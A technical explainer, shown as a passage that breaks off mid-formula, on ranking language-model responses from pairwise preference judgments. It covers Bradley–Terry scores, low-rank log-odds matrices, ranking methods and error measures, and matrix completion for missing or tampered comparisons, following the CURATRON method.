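# Ranking language-model responses from pairwise judgments when some are missing or deliberately false

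## What does it take to rank responses from pairwise judgments?

Ranking from pairwise comparisons means ordering a set of items using only judgments that compare two at a time. Sports leagues have long done this, and developers of language models, the programs that write text in reply to a prompt, now depend on it too. The items they rank are *responses*, usually a model's answers to a prompt, and a *rater* is the person or model that judges which of two responses is better.

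Collections of pairwise judgments usually have gaps, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Some judgments may also be deliberately false, since some volunteers may want a particular answer to win. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) proposes a way to fix both problems. The method relies on a table of honest judgments, put on the right scale, containing far less information than its size suggests.

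### Why compare two at a time?

When raters give each response a mark, they apply different standards, so one person's 4 out of 5 is another's 3. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the public model-comparison website described in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise votes because they saw no easy way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Gleich and Lim (2011), in *Rank Aggregation via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, add that most people can weigh only five to nine alternatives at once, so comparing two films is easier than ranking twenty.

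Models that act as raters also do better with pairs. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gave five model raters 403 pairs of responses, each with one response that used a user's history properly and one that made an error. When the raters marked responses singly from 1 to 5, they put the right one ahead in 63.0% of pairs. When they saw both together, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time. The single marks tied in 35.9% of pairs and favoured the wrong response in only about 1%, so much of the gain comes from forcing a decision where the five-point scale allowed a tie. *MENLO* (2025) points to another benefit of showing responses together. Models that still gave each response its own grade agreed with human preferences more often when they saw the two side by side, by up to 18 percentage points.

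Pairwise judgments have their own problems. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), comparison can magnify unimportant differences of tone or style, and it can produce cycles in which a rater prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The order of the responses also matters. In *PersEvalBench*, raters made the same choice in 90.5% of cases when the two responses swapped places, so roughly one verdict in ten depended on the order.

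### Training data and leaderboards

Developers use pairwise judgments for two purposes, one of which is training. Raters compare several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a model to produce more answers like the winners, either through a separate scoring function (a reward model) or directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Nguyen and colleagues, who have this use in mind, argue that a good ranking of several varied answers lets a developer train on all the comparisons or only on the best or worst answers.

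The other purpose is a leaderboard, which ranks the models themselves rather than their responses. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. The same mathematics applies to both purposes, but the data differ greatly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that in training data, a given answer is typically compared only once. A method that needs many votes on each pair is therefore far better suited to a leaderboard than to most existing training sets.

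### The preference matrix

For n responses, the *preference matrix* P is an n × n table whose entry P_ij (row i, column j) is the probability that a rater prefers response i to response j. If P_ij is 0.7, then P_ji must be 0.3. The diagonal entries, which compare each response with itself, are set to 0.5 by convention. One entry for each pair of responses is therefore enough to fill in the table, which makes n(n−1)/2 entries, or 10 for five responses and 1,225 for fifty.

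Nobody observes these probabilities. What a researcher has is votes, and the obvious estimate is the share of them that i won. Niranjan and Rajkumar (2017), in *Inductive Pairwise Ranking*, set this up as a survey of K users, in which y_ij^k equals 1 if user k prefers i to j and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then

P̂_ij = (y_ij^1 + y_ij^2 + … + y_ij^K) / K.

If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the entry for A against B is 0.73 and the entry for B against A is 0.27. Nguyen and colleagues start from the same estimate, and what they can prove depends heavily on K, the number of comparisons per pair.

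### The Bradley–Terry model and log-odds

The 1,225 numbers for fifty responses could in principle be anything. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, ties them together. It gives each response i a single score θ_i, higher for better, and makes the probability depend only on the difference between two scores:

P_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)).

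Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and as one response's lead grows, its probability approaches 1 without reaching it. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because the differences between scores stay the same. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the model reduces the number of free parameters from n(n−1)/2 to n−1. For 50 responses, 49 numbers therefore determine all 1,225 pairwise probabilities. However, the model cannot represent circular preferences, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, as in rock–paper–scissors.

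The *log-odds transform* recovers the score differences from the exponential. It maps a probability p to log(p/(1−p)), where log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.75, or odds of three to one, becomes log 3, about 1.10; a probability of 0.5 becomes 0; and lower probabilities become negative. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that i beats j are e^(θ_i − θ_j), so the log-odds are θ_i − θ_j. Applying the transform to every entry of P gives the *log-odds matrix*, whose entries are score differences.

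In the CURATRON paper, Nguyen and colleagues write the model with the opposite sign, as P_ij = e^(−w_i)/(e^(−w_i) + e^(−w_j)), so a response with a larger w loses more often. Setting w_i = −θ_i recovers the formula above. This substitution reverses the order of the scores but does not change the probabilities.

### Five responses, A to E

Take five responses with scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Their log-odds matrix shows the lead of the row's response over the column's.

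| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **C** | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **D** | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **E** | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Leads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.731, 0.881, 0.953 and 0.982, which gives the preference matrix.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.982 |
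| **B** | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| **C** | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| **D** | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| **E** | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 |

The log-odds matrix is extremely repetitive. Keep columns A and B and erase the rest. Column C is twice column B minus column A: the top entry is 2×1 − 0 = 2, the next is 2×0 − (−1) = 1, and so on down. Column D is three times B minus twice A, and column E is four times B minus three times A. Two columns suffice to rebuild all five, and one would not, since no multiple of column A gives column B. *Matrix rank* is the name for this count of independent columns, and here it is 2. (It has nothing to do with a response's place in a ranking.)

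This holds for any scores that are not all equal. Write θ for the column of scores, **1** for a column of ones, and a raised T for laying a column on its side. Then θ**1**ᵀ is a table in which every column is θ, and **1**θᵀ is a table in which every row is θ. Subtracting one from the other leaves θ_i − θ_j in row i and column j:

log-odds matrix = θ**1**ᵀ − **1**θᵀ.

Every column is thus θ minus a constant, which makes it a combination of θ and the all-ones vector, however many responses there are. Massimino and Davenport (2013), in *One-Bit Matrix Completion for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, and Gleich and Lim before them used this form to recover scores from partial data. The conversion to log-odds is essential, because the table of probabilities above has matrix rank 5 rather than 2. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *When can we rank well from comparisons …?*, studied the broader class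 of preference matrices that have low rank after some such transform, which includes Bradley–Terry as a special case.

Matrix rank is sensitive to small changes, though. A tiny change to one pair in the example raises it from 2 to 4. *Singular values* provide a graded measure. Any matrix is a sum of layers, each a single column pattern multiplied by a single row pattern, and the singular values are the sizes of those layers, from largest to smallest. The number of non-zero singular values equals the matrix rank. In the example, the singular values are 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 and 0. Each entry in the table is the negative of its mirror image, so the non-zero singular values come in equal pairs and the matrix rank is always even, a fact that Gleich and Lim rely on.

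A table from real votes might instead be close to rank 2, meaning that it has two large singular values and several small ones. Nguyen and colleagues treat closeness to rank 2 as a sign of good data and a higher rank as a hint of noise or tampering. A higher rank is only a hint because raters whose honest preferences are circular also raise it. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) proposes a model for that case, which keeps the mirror-image property but does not require the entries to be score differences.

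A matrix is *sparse* when nearly all its entries are zero. The log-odds matrix above is not sparse, since only its diagonal is zero. But if someone alters the entry for B against D and its mirror image, the matrix of *changes* has only two non-zero entries out of 25, and with fifty responses it would have two out of 2,500. Robust PCA, which CURATRON uses to find false entries, splits a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part.

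### Noise, gaps and tampering

**Sampling noise** arises because honest raters disagree, so a finite number of votes only approximates the true preference rate. For A against B, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.14 with 10 votes, 0.044 with 100 and 0.014 with 1,000. This noise slightly affects every entry and shrinks as K grows, which is why *Spectral MLE* (Chen and Suh, 2015) measures data quality by the number of repeated comparisons. On the log-odds scale, lopsided pairs cause a further problem. Ten raters who compare A with E will all choose A about 83% of the time, and a unanimous vote has infinite log-odds, so such entries must be moved away from 0 and 1 before the transform is applied. With one vote per pair, as in typical training data, every entry is 0 or 1 and needs this adjustment.

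A **missing comparison** is a pair that no one judged. Comparisons are usually missing because judgments are expensive to collect. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that the preference data for Meta's Llama 2 model cost about $8 million, out of a training cost of $20–45 million. Study design can also leave gaps. Chiang and colleagues deliberately steered votes towards pairs of similar models, where the outcome was least certain. The researcher at least knows which cells in the table of comparisons are empty. *Matrix completion* fills them in by assuming that the table has low rank.

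Some patterns of missing comparisons make a full ranking impossible with any method. Suppose raters compare A with B, and compare C, D and E with one another, but never compare responses across the two groups. Adding 10 to the scores of both A and B would fit the votes equally well, so the data can't show whether A ranks above C. The comparisons have to link every response to every other, directly or through a chain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists this among the assumptions behind Chatbot Arena's scores, along with unbiased sampling of the match-ups.

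A **corrupted comparison** is a pair whose recorded preference an adversary has altered. The altered entry looks like any other, its error can be any size, and collecting more honest votes on other pairs doesn't correct it. Nguyen and colleagues write the observed log-odds matrix as the sum of the true matrix, a sparse matrix of corruptions and a matrix of sampling noise. They allow corruptions anywhere in the matrix and in either direction, but limit the number in each row and column.

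### False entries and dishonest raters

The adversary in that set-up edits cells of a finished table, whereas a dishonest rater casts votes that are then averaged with everyone else's. Suppose one rater in five reports the opposite of an honest preference on every pair. The entry for A against B drops from 0.731 to 0.639, and the entry for A against E drops from 0.982 to 0.789. In log-odds, leads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become about 0.57, 0.99, 1.22 and 1.32. All ten pairs change, so the table of changes is about as dense as it can be, even though four raters in five told the truth. The order from A to E stays the same in this example, but the score differences are badly wrong, and a method that looks for a few outlying cells would not find any.

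Dishonest raters can also cause sparse corruption if they coordinate on a few pairs and vote honestly on the rest. To make B appear to beat A, they would need to cast just under a third of the votes on that pair, all for B. Sparse corruption describes this attack reasonably well but is a poor description of general trolling.

The difference also affects what anyone can do about malicious raters. In the workshop version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the comparisons their method filters out could help identify these raters. But the averaged table no longer records who cast each vote, so this would require going back to the individual votes. Chiang and colleagues start from individual votes and test whether those from a single internet address are consistent with past votes on the same match-ups. Models of dishonest raters also need votes labelled by rater, which a preference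 matrix alone does not contain.

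## How is a table of preferences turned into a ranking, and how is the ranking's error measured?

When a complete preference table follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, every sensible method produces the same ranking. Real tables contain noise, gaps and sometimes false entries, so different methods can produce different rankings. The choice of error measure also matters, because a ranking with one serious mistake can score well on one measure and badly on another.

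### Four ranking methods

*Copeland ranking* gives a response one point for every other response that it beats with probability above one half, then sorts the responses by points. A win probability of 0.51 earns the same point as one of 0.99. In the clean five-response example, A to E get 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Nguyen and colleagues use Copeland ranking as the last step of CURATRON, after the algorithm has filled in the missing entries and filtered out suspected false ones.

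*Borda count* does use the margins. In the version that Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) tested against their own method in *Rank Centrality*, a response's score is its number of wins divided by its number of comparisons. When every pair has the same number of votes, this score equals the average of the response's row in the preference matrix, excluding the diagonal. In the clean example, the scores are 0.887, 0.708, 0.500, 0.292 and 0.113.

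Borda count goes wrong when responses face different opponents. Suppose raters judge only four pairs: A–B, B–E, C–E and C–D. A wins 73.1% of its votes, all against B. C wins 80.6%, because it faces only D and E. Borda count therefore wrongly puts C above A, and more votes on the same four pairs would not help. Negahban and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with 400 items, each compared with about 60 others. As the number of votes per pair, K, grew, the error of Borda count levelled off above zero, while the errors of maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality shrank in proportion to 1/√K.

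*Maximum likelihood* looks for the Bradley–Terry scores that make the observed votes most probable. With K votes on each compared pair, it maximises

Σ [ P̂_ij log p_ij + (1 − P̂_ij) log(1 − p_ij) ],

where p_ij is the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j and the sum runs over the compared pairs. This is a form of logistic regression, and it has no false peaks for a computer to get stuck on. At the best scores, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each response as that response actually had. The opponents are part of the prediction, so an easy schedule no longer helps. With enough votes on the four pairs above, maximum likelihood would find that A leads B by 1, B leads E by 3, C leads E by 2 and C leads D by 1, which fixes all five scores. When every pair has the same number of votes, the schedules are identical and maximum likelihood gives the same order as Borda count.

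A response that wins every vote has no finite best score, because raising its score always improves the fit slightly. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, study a version that subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores, which keeps the scores finite.

*Rank Centrality* scores responses with a random walk. From response i, the walk moves to response j with probability P̂_ji / d_max, where P̂_ji is the share of votes between the two that j won and d_max is the largest number of opponents any response has. Otherwise, it stays at i. The walk tends to move from losers to winners, and a response's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. A win over a strong response counts for more because the walk is at that response more often and so has more chances to move from it to the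 winner.

Under Bradley–Terry, these shares are proportional to e^θ. If they start out that way, the traffic from i to j is proportional to

e^θ_i × e^θ_j / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j),

which does not change when i and j swap places. Equal traffic flows in both directions, so the shares stay as they are. In the clean example they are 63.6%, 23.4%, 8.6%, 3.2% and 1.2%. The method needs comparisons that link all the responses, as any full ranking does.

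### Pair error and Kendall's tau

The main error measure in the CURATRON paper is the *pair error*, written dist, which is the fraction of all pairs that a ranking puts in the wrong order:

dist(σ, P) = (number of pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n−1)/2).

Here σ(i) is the position of response i, with 1 for the best. A pair is in the wrong order if P_ij is above one half but i is ranked below j. A perfect ranking has a pair error of 0, a complete reversal has 1, and a random order has 0.5 on average.

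P in this formula is the true preference matrix. Niranjan and Rajkumar, who used the same measure earlier, stress that their guarantee applies to the true matrix and not just the table of collected votes. A ranking can agree with almost every vote and still be wrong if the votes are wrong. Researchers can calculate the true pair error only in a simulation or on a dataset with a trusted reference ranking.

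*Kendall's tau* is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, every pair that isn't wrong is right, so

tau = 1 − 2 × pair error.

A perfect ranking has a tau of 1, a reversed one has a tau of −1, and random rankings average 0. Tau and pair error contain the same information, but they are easy to misread side by side because a pair error of 0.1 corresponds to a tau of 0.8.

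### The damage from one false entry

Suppose an adversary reverses the comparison between A and E in the five-response example. A's lead over E in the log-odds matrix changes from +4 to −4, and the mirror entry changes from −4 to +4. The probability that A beats E falls from 0.982 to 0.018. The other nine pairs stay correct.

Averaging each row of a complete log-odds matrix is a simple way to get scores. This gives the least-squares fit, which is the principle behind HodgeRank. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) compares HodgeRank with other methods. On the clean matrix, the row averages equal the true scores. After the change, A's row is 0, 1, 2, 3, −4, which averages 0.4, and E's row averages −0.4. The other methods give the following results on the same damaged table.

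| | True score | Row average | Borda count | Maximum likelihood | Rank Centrality | Copeland points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0.4 | 0.646 | 0.51 | 0.312 | 3 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 0.708 | 0.75 | 0.331 | 3 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.149 | 2 |
| **D** | −1 | −1 | 0.292 | −0.75 | 0.069 | 1 |
| **E** | −2 | −0.4 | 0.354 | −0.51 | 0.139 | 1 |

Row averages, Borda count, maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality all produce the order B, A, C, E, D. Two of the ten pairs, A–B and D–E, are in the wrong order, so the pair error is 0.2 and tau is 0.6. The adversary changed the entry for A against E, which moved A below B and E above D even though the entries for those two pairs were not false.

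Copeland ranking gives A and B three points each, and D and E one point each. It puts no pair in the wrong order, but the pair error depends on how the sorting program breaks the two ties. The error could be 0, 0.1 or 0.2, and it averages 0.1 if the program breaks ties at random. The simple formula for tau also fails when there are ties. Eight pairs are right, none is wrong and two are tied, so tau is 0.8, but the formula gives 1 for a pair error of 0. Counting each tie as half an error makes the formula give 0.8 as well.

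The size of the false entry affects some methods much more than others. If the adversary enters −20 instead of −4, A's row average drops to −2.8 and E's rises to 2.8. Ranking by row average then gives E, B, C, D, A, with seven of the ten pairs wrong. Borda count hardly changes, because the probability was already close to 0 and cannot go below it. Copeland points do not change, because a false comparison of any size can take at most one point from one response and give one to another. Copeland is therefore a sensible last step for a method that may leave a few false entries in place, but it often produces ties and discards all information about margins.

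### The ranking with the fewest disagreements

A more direct approach would be to choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest entries in the table. In the damaged example, this method recovers the true order, A to E, because that order contradicts only the false A–E entry and every other order contradicts more.

Each preference can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. If no preferences are circular, the arrows fit a single order, which Copeland ranking finds. The general problem is harder because tables can contain cycles. The false entry creates some, such as A beats B, B beats E, E beats A. Any ranking must contradict at least one arrow in each cycle. The task is to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle, which computer scientists call the *minimum feedback arc set* problem. *Minimum Weighted Feedback Arc Sets* (2024) describes the weighted form,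 in which some arrows count more than others. Once the cycles are gone, a standard sort produces the ranking. In a complete table where all arrows count equally, the result is the Kemeny ranking of voting theory, as *Voting with the Graph* notes.

Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of responses. Five responses can be ordered in 120 ways, and fifteen in about 1.3 trillion. An exact method can handle fifteen without trying every order by building up the answer from the 32,768 subsets of the responses, but the number of subsets doubles with each added response. Ailon (2011) points out in *Active Learning Ranking from Pairwise Preferences with Almost Optimal Query Complexity* that a polynomial-time method by Kenyon and Schudy can get as close to the best ranking as the user likes, though its running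 time may rise steeply as the user demands more accuracy.

Copeland ranking is much simpler but has a weaker guarantee. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra (2006), in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, proved that sorting by number of wins contradicts at most five times as many comparisons as the best ranking. Their theorem also covers Borda count on a complete table of probabilities, if the error for placing i above j is the probability that j beats i. In the damaged example, the worst way of breaking Copeland's ties gives B, A, C, E, D. That order contradicts three entries in the damaged table (A–B, D–E and A–E), while the best order contradicts one, a ratio of 3.

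The factor-of-five guarantee is weak when even the best ranking contradicts many of the comparisons. If the best ranking contradicts 10% of them, Copeland could contradict 50%, which is no better than a random order. If the best contradicts 20%, the guarantee excludes nothing. Coppersmith and colleagues also showed that the factor can't be improved, because on some tables the ratio comes as close to 5 as one likes, however ties are broken. The guarantee is strongest when the table has no cycles. The best ranking then contradicts no comparisons, so Copeland contradicts none either and finds the right order exactly. CURATRON relies on this, since its earlier steps aim to bring the table close to a Bradley–Terry table, which has no cycles.

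The guarantee limits how much Copeland's ranking disagrees with the table in hand, but a developer cares about the true preferences. Nguyen and colleagues connect the two using a result of Rajkumar and Agarwal. Suppose the true preferences contain no cycles and the table has the wrong winner for a fraction f of the pairs. The true ranking then disagrees with the table on a fraction f of the pairs, so the ranking that best fits the table disagrees on at most f, and Copeland's on at most 5f. Because the table itself is wrong on f, Copeland's ranking disagrees with the true preferences on at most 5f + f = 6f. In the damaged example, f is 0.1, so the bound is 0.6, but the actual pair error is at most 0.2.

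### Positions and the top of the ranking

Pair error does not depend on how far a response moves or where in the ranking the mistakes occur. *Spearman's footrule* measures distance by adding up how many positions each response is from its correct place:

footrule = Σ |σ(i) − σ*(i)|,

where σ*(i) is the correct position. The damaged order B, A, C, E, D has a footrule of 4, since four responses are each one place off. Now compare the orders C, B, A, D, E and B, C, D, A, E. Both put three pairs in the wrong order, so both have a pair error of 0.3. The footrule is 4 for the order that starts with C and 6 for the one that starts with B, where A has fallen three places. The two measures can't drift far apart, though. Ailon cites a classic inequality by which the footrule is always between one and two times the number of misordered pairs.

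*Top-k error* considers only the best k responses. One simple version is the share of the true top k that is missing from the estimated top k:

top-k error = 1 − (number of responses in both top-k sets) / k.

For the damaged order B, A, C, E, D, the top-1 error is 1 because B has replaced A. The top-2 and top-3 errors are 0 because both sets contain the right responses, though in the wrong order. The top-4 error is 0.25 because E has replaced D.

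How hard the top k is to find depends on the gap at the cut-off. Chen and colleagues define this gap as

Δ_k = (w_k − w_(k+1)) / w_max, with w = e^θ.

They prove that maximum likelihood with a penalty and Rank Centrality can both identify the top k exactly from a total number of comparisons proportional to n log n / Δ_k². The result assumes that raters compare randomly chosen pairs and that the range of scores stays fixed as n grows. Under these assumptions, no method can reduce the number of comparisons by more than a constant factor. In the clean example, the gap Δ_k is 0.63 between A and B but 0.03 between D and E, so by this formula, separating the top four from E takes about 400 times as many comparisons as separating A from the rest. They also warn against judging a ranking by its average score error, since a method can estimate most scores well and still make large errors on the best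 responses.

Negahban and colleagues offer a compromise between pair error and top-k error. Their measure adds up (w_i − w_j)² over the misordered pairs, divides by 2n times the sum of the squared w values, and takes the square root. Because w is e^θ, a difference of 1 in θ makes a much larger difference in w at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. In the clean example, swapping A and B gives an error of 0.186, while swapping D and E gives 0.009. The pair error is 0.1 for either swap. Swapping two responses with nearly equal scores gives almost no error wherever they rank, which seems right because raters barely distinguish between them.

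### Errors in the table

Nguyen and colleagues also compare the recovered table with the original, cell by cell. The *normalised Frobenius error* divides the size of the difference by the size of the original:

NFE = √(Σ (P_ij − P̄_ij)²) / √(Σ P_ij²),

where P̄ is the recovered matrix and both sums cover all cells. The *entrywise correlation* is the ordinary correlation coefficient between corresponding cells:

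corr = Σ (P_ij − m)(P̄_ij − m̄) / √( Σ (P_ij − m)² × Σ (P̄_ij − m̄)² ),

where m and m̄ are the average entries. In a complete preference matrix both averages are 0.5. For the reversed A–E entry, the normalised Frobenius error is 0.46 and the correlation is 0.64. The same change on the log-odds scale gives 1.13 and 0.36, so these figures mean little without the scale.

Neither measure reliably indicates how accurate the ranking is. If five responses have almost equal scores, 0.04, 0.02, 0, −0.02 and −0.04, and every preference is reversed, the pair error is 1, the worst possible. The normalised Frobenius error is only 0.04, because every probability stays close to 0.5. The correlation is −1, which does show the reversal in this case.

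The opposite happens in the earlier case of one dishonest rater in five, where the normalised Frobenius error is 0.22 but the pair error is 0. The correlation is exactly 1, so it gives no sign of the attack. This is because the false votes pull every probability towards 0.5 by the same proportion, and uniform shrinking doesn't change a correlation.

The scale of the normalised Frobenius error is also misleading, because the entries of a preference matrix are centred on 0.5, which makes the denominator large. In the CURATRON paper's single-prompt experiment, the fifteen scores run from 0.20 to 0.95, so all the probabilities are fairly close to 0.5. A table with 0.5 in every cell contains no information about the ranking, yet its error there would be only about 0.15, so an error of a few per cent is less impressive than it sounds.

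### Which measure suits which use?

The right measure for training data depends on which pairs the developer uses. If the developer trains on every pair in the ranking, pair error is the right measure, because it equals the share of training examples that mark the worse response as better. But developers often use only some of the pairs. In their training experiment, Nguyen and colleagues matched each of the top three responses to a prompt with seven of the 21 lowest, for 21 training pairs per prompt.

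With 34 responses to a prompt, there are 561 pairs to rank. If an adversary moves the worst response to first place, 33 pairs are wrong, a pair error of only 6%, but seven of the 21 training pairs now train the model to prefer the worst response. If instead the ten responses between the top three and the bottom 21 are ranked in reverse order, the pair error is higher, at 8%, but the training pairs don't change. Top-3 error better reflects the effect on training in these cases, since it is one third when the worst response is moved to first place and 0 when the middle is reversed. But it treats a fourth-best response in the top three as no better than the worst one, so where a reference ranking exists, the most direct check is to count the reversed pairs among those selected for training.

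A leaderboard publishes a position for every model, so measures that cover the whole ranking suit it better. Kendall's tau is a reasonable summary, but the footrule divided by n is easier to explain, because it is the average number of places by which a model is off. Negahban and colleagues used this average on a *Washington Post* poll about who had had the worst year in Washington. They removed some of the comparisons among 67 political figures and organisations, then measured how far each method's ranking moved from the one it gave on the full data. The rankings from Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood moved less than the one from Borda count. Nobody knew the correct ranking, so this tested stability rather than accuracy, but a leaderboard operator can also run the test without one. Top-1 error should be reported separately because readers pay most attention to first place, and swaps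 between nearly tied models should count for less than they do in tau or the footrule.

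## How can missing comparisons be filled in?

The ranking methods described so far work directly from the comparisons that raters made. Before ranking, matrix completion uses the low rank of the log-odds matrix to fill in the pairs that nobody judged.

A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose no rater compares A with E in the five-response example, and write L_ij for the lead of i over j in the log-odds matrix. In any table of matrix rank 2 whose entries are the negatives of their mirror images, the leads among four responses satisfy a fixed equation. For A, B, D and E it is

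L_AB × L_DE − L_AD × L_BE + L_AE × L_BD = 0.

Substituting the five known leads gives 1×1 − 3×3 + 2 L_AE = 0, so the missing lead is 4, which is correct. With real votes, different sets of four responses give slightly different estimates of a missing lead, and many cells may be empty. Completion algorithms therefore fit one low-rank table to all the known entries.

### Low-rank pairwise ranking

Rajkumar and Agarwal built a ranking method on this idea, called low-rank pairwise ranking. It takes the share of votes each response won against each opponent it faced and converts these shares with a *link function*, a strictly increasing function that maps probabilities onto the real numbers, such as the log-odds transform. A completion algorithm then fills in the missing values, and the inverse of the link function turns the completed table back into probabilities. Finally, a method such as Copeland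 ranking produces the order. Converting back to probabilities doesn't affect Copeland ranking, which ignores margins, but it would affect Borda count.

The completion algorithm is OptSpace, which Keshavan, Montanari and Oh published in 2010 in *Matrix Completion from a Few Entries*. The user supplies the matrix rank r, and the algorithm initially sets the missing entries to zero. The first step, trimming, empties any row or column with more than about twice the average number of known entries, because a heavily observed row would otherwise dominate the largest singular values. The second step, a truncated singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into layers, keeps the r largest, and scales them up to compensate for the zeros. The third step restores the trimmed entries and adjusts the low-rank matrix by gradient descent, a series of small changes that each reduce the squared error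 on the known entries.

In the example with A–E missing, there is nothing to trim. The table with zeros in the two empty cells has singular values 5.56, 5.56, 1.76, 1.76 and 0. Keeping the first two and scaling up gives A a lead of about 0.9 over E, which is far too low because the zeros lower the estimate. The gradient step then raises the lead to 4, the only value that lets a table of matrix rank 2 match all the other entries. Since the singular values come in equal pairs, r should be even to avoid splitting a pair.

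### Incoherence

A low-rank matrix can still be impossible to complete. Suppose one of fifty responses is much better than the others, which are all equally good. The log-odds matrix has rank 2, but all its non-zero entries lie in one row and one column. If raters never judge the better response, every known entry is zero and the data contain no information about it.

*Incoherence*, written μ, measures how close a matrix is to this extreme. Take r perpendicular columns of length 1 that together generate every column of the matrix, and place them side by side in an n × r table U. The squared lengths of the rows of U always add up to r, so their average is r/n. Incoherence compares the largest with that average:

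μ = (n/r) × max_i ‖row i of U‖².

The coherence μ ranges from 1, when all rows have equal influence, to n/r, when one row has the most influence a row can have. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) describes limits on μ as a standard assumption in low-rank estimation, because they stop information from concentrating in a few rows or columns.

Under Bradley–Terry, the squared length of row i is 1/n + (θ_i − θ̄)² / Σ(θ_j − θ̄)², where θ̄ is the average score. For the five responses, these squared lengths are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, so μ is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the scores are evenly spaced, μ stays below 2 for any number of responses. If one of fifty responses is exceptional and the rest are tied, μ is 25, the maximum. This could easily happen when a developer compares one strong answer with many weak ones.

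### The n log n guarantee

Rajkumar and Agarwal proved that their method finds a good ranking from comparisons of about n log n randomly chosen pairs. Earlier researchers had proved similar results for Bradley–Terry and for a model in which votes are noisy copies of one fixed order. Rajkumar and Agarwal's advance was to cover a wider class of preferences.

The n log n figure counts pairs, and each pair needs several votes. In a table of earlier results, Niranjan and Rajkumar list the requirement for a matrix of rank r as on the order of n r log n pairs, with r log n votes on each. These are growth rates with unspecified constants. If the constants were 1, then for r = 2 a set of 1,000 responses would need about 13,800 of its 499,500 pairs, with 14 votes each. Fifteen responses would need about 81 of their 105 pairs, so a developer ranking a dozen or so answers to one prompt would save few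 comparisons.

The guarantee also has several conditions:

- The selection of pairs must be random. A platform that sends more votes to close match-ups breaks this condition.
- The user must know the link and the matrix rank.
- The transformed table must have low incoherence.
- Probabilities very close to 0 or 1 are a problem because the log-odds transform magnifies their sampling noise, and probabilities very close to one half are a problem because a small error reverses the preference.
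- The true preferences must contain no cycles, or there is no correct ranking to find.

### The nuclear norm and the table of odds

Finding the table of lowest matrix rank that fits the known entries is hard in general. Gleich and Lim instead minimised the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the table's singular values, which tends to push the small ones to zero. This problem is also convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a false minimum. They then scored each response by the average of its row in the completed table.

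The replacement is not exact. In the five-response example, if the other nine leads stay fixed, the table with the smallest nuclear norm has a lead of 2.45 for A over E rather than 4. The nuclear norm penalises large entries as well as high rank, so minimising it shrinks a large missing lead. The ranking is still correct here. Theorems guarantee exact recovery for large, incoherent tables with enough entries observed at random, but five responses are too few for them to apply.

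*Ranking Recovery from Limited Comparisons using Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Levy, Vahid and Giryes, 2018) uses the odds themselves rather than their logarithms. With w = e^θ, the odds that i beats j are w_i/w_j. In a table of these odds, every column is a multiple of every other, so the table has matrix rank 1. The algorithm writes the table as one column times one row. It solves for the best row with the column fixed, then for the best column with the row fixed, and repeats.

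Odds are hard to estimate from few votes. As with log-odds, a unanimous vote gives an infinite value. The estimated ratio also differs on average from the true one, and entries for lopsided pairs are much noisier than those for close ones. Levy and colleagues cap the largest entries and replace least squares with maximum likelihood. After every round, they also average the column and row estimates of each score. Once the two estimates agree, the win probability follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so the final method is close to an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit.

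Their theorem covers the version for noise-free data and asks for a remarkable number of comparisons. The share of pairs that raters must judge is at least

(8/3)(γ + 1) × R² × (ln n / n) × ln(n / 2Δ) × 144,

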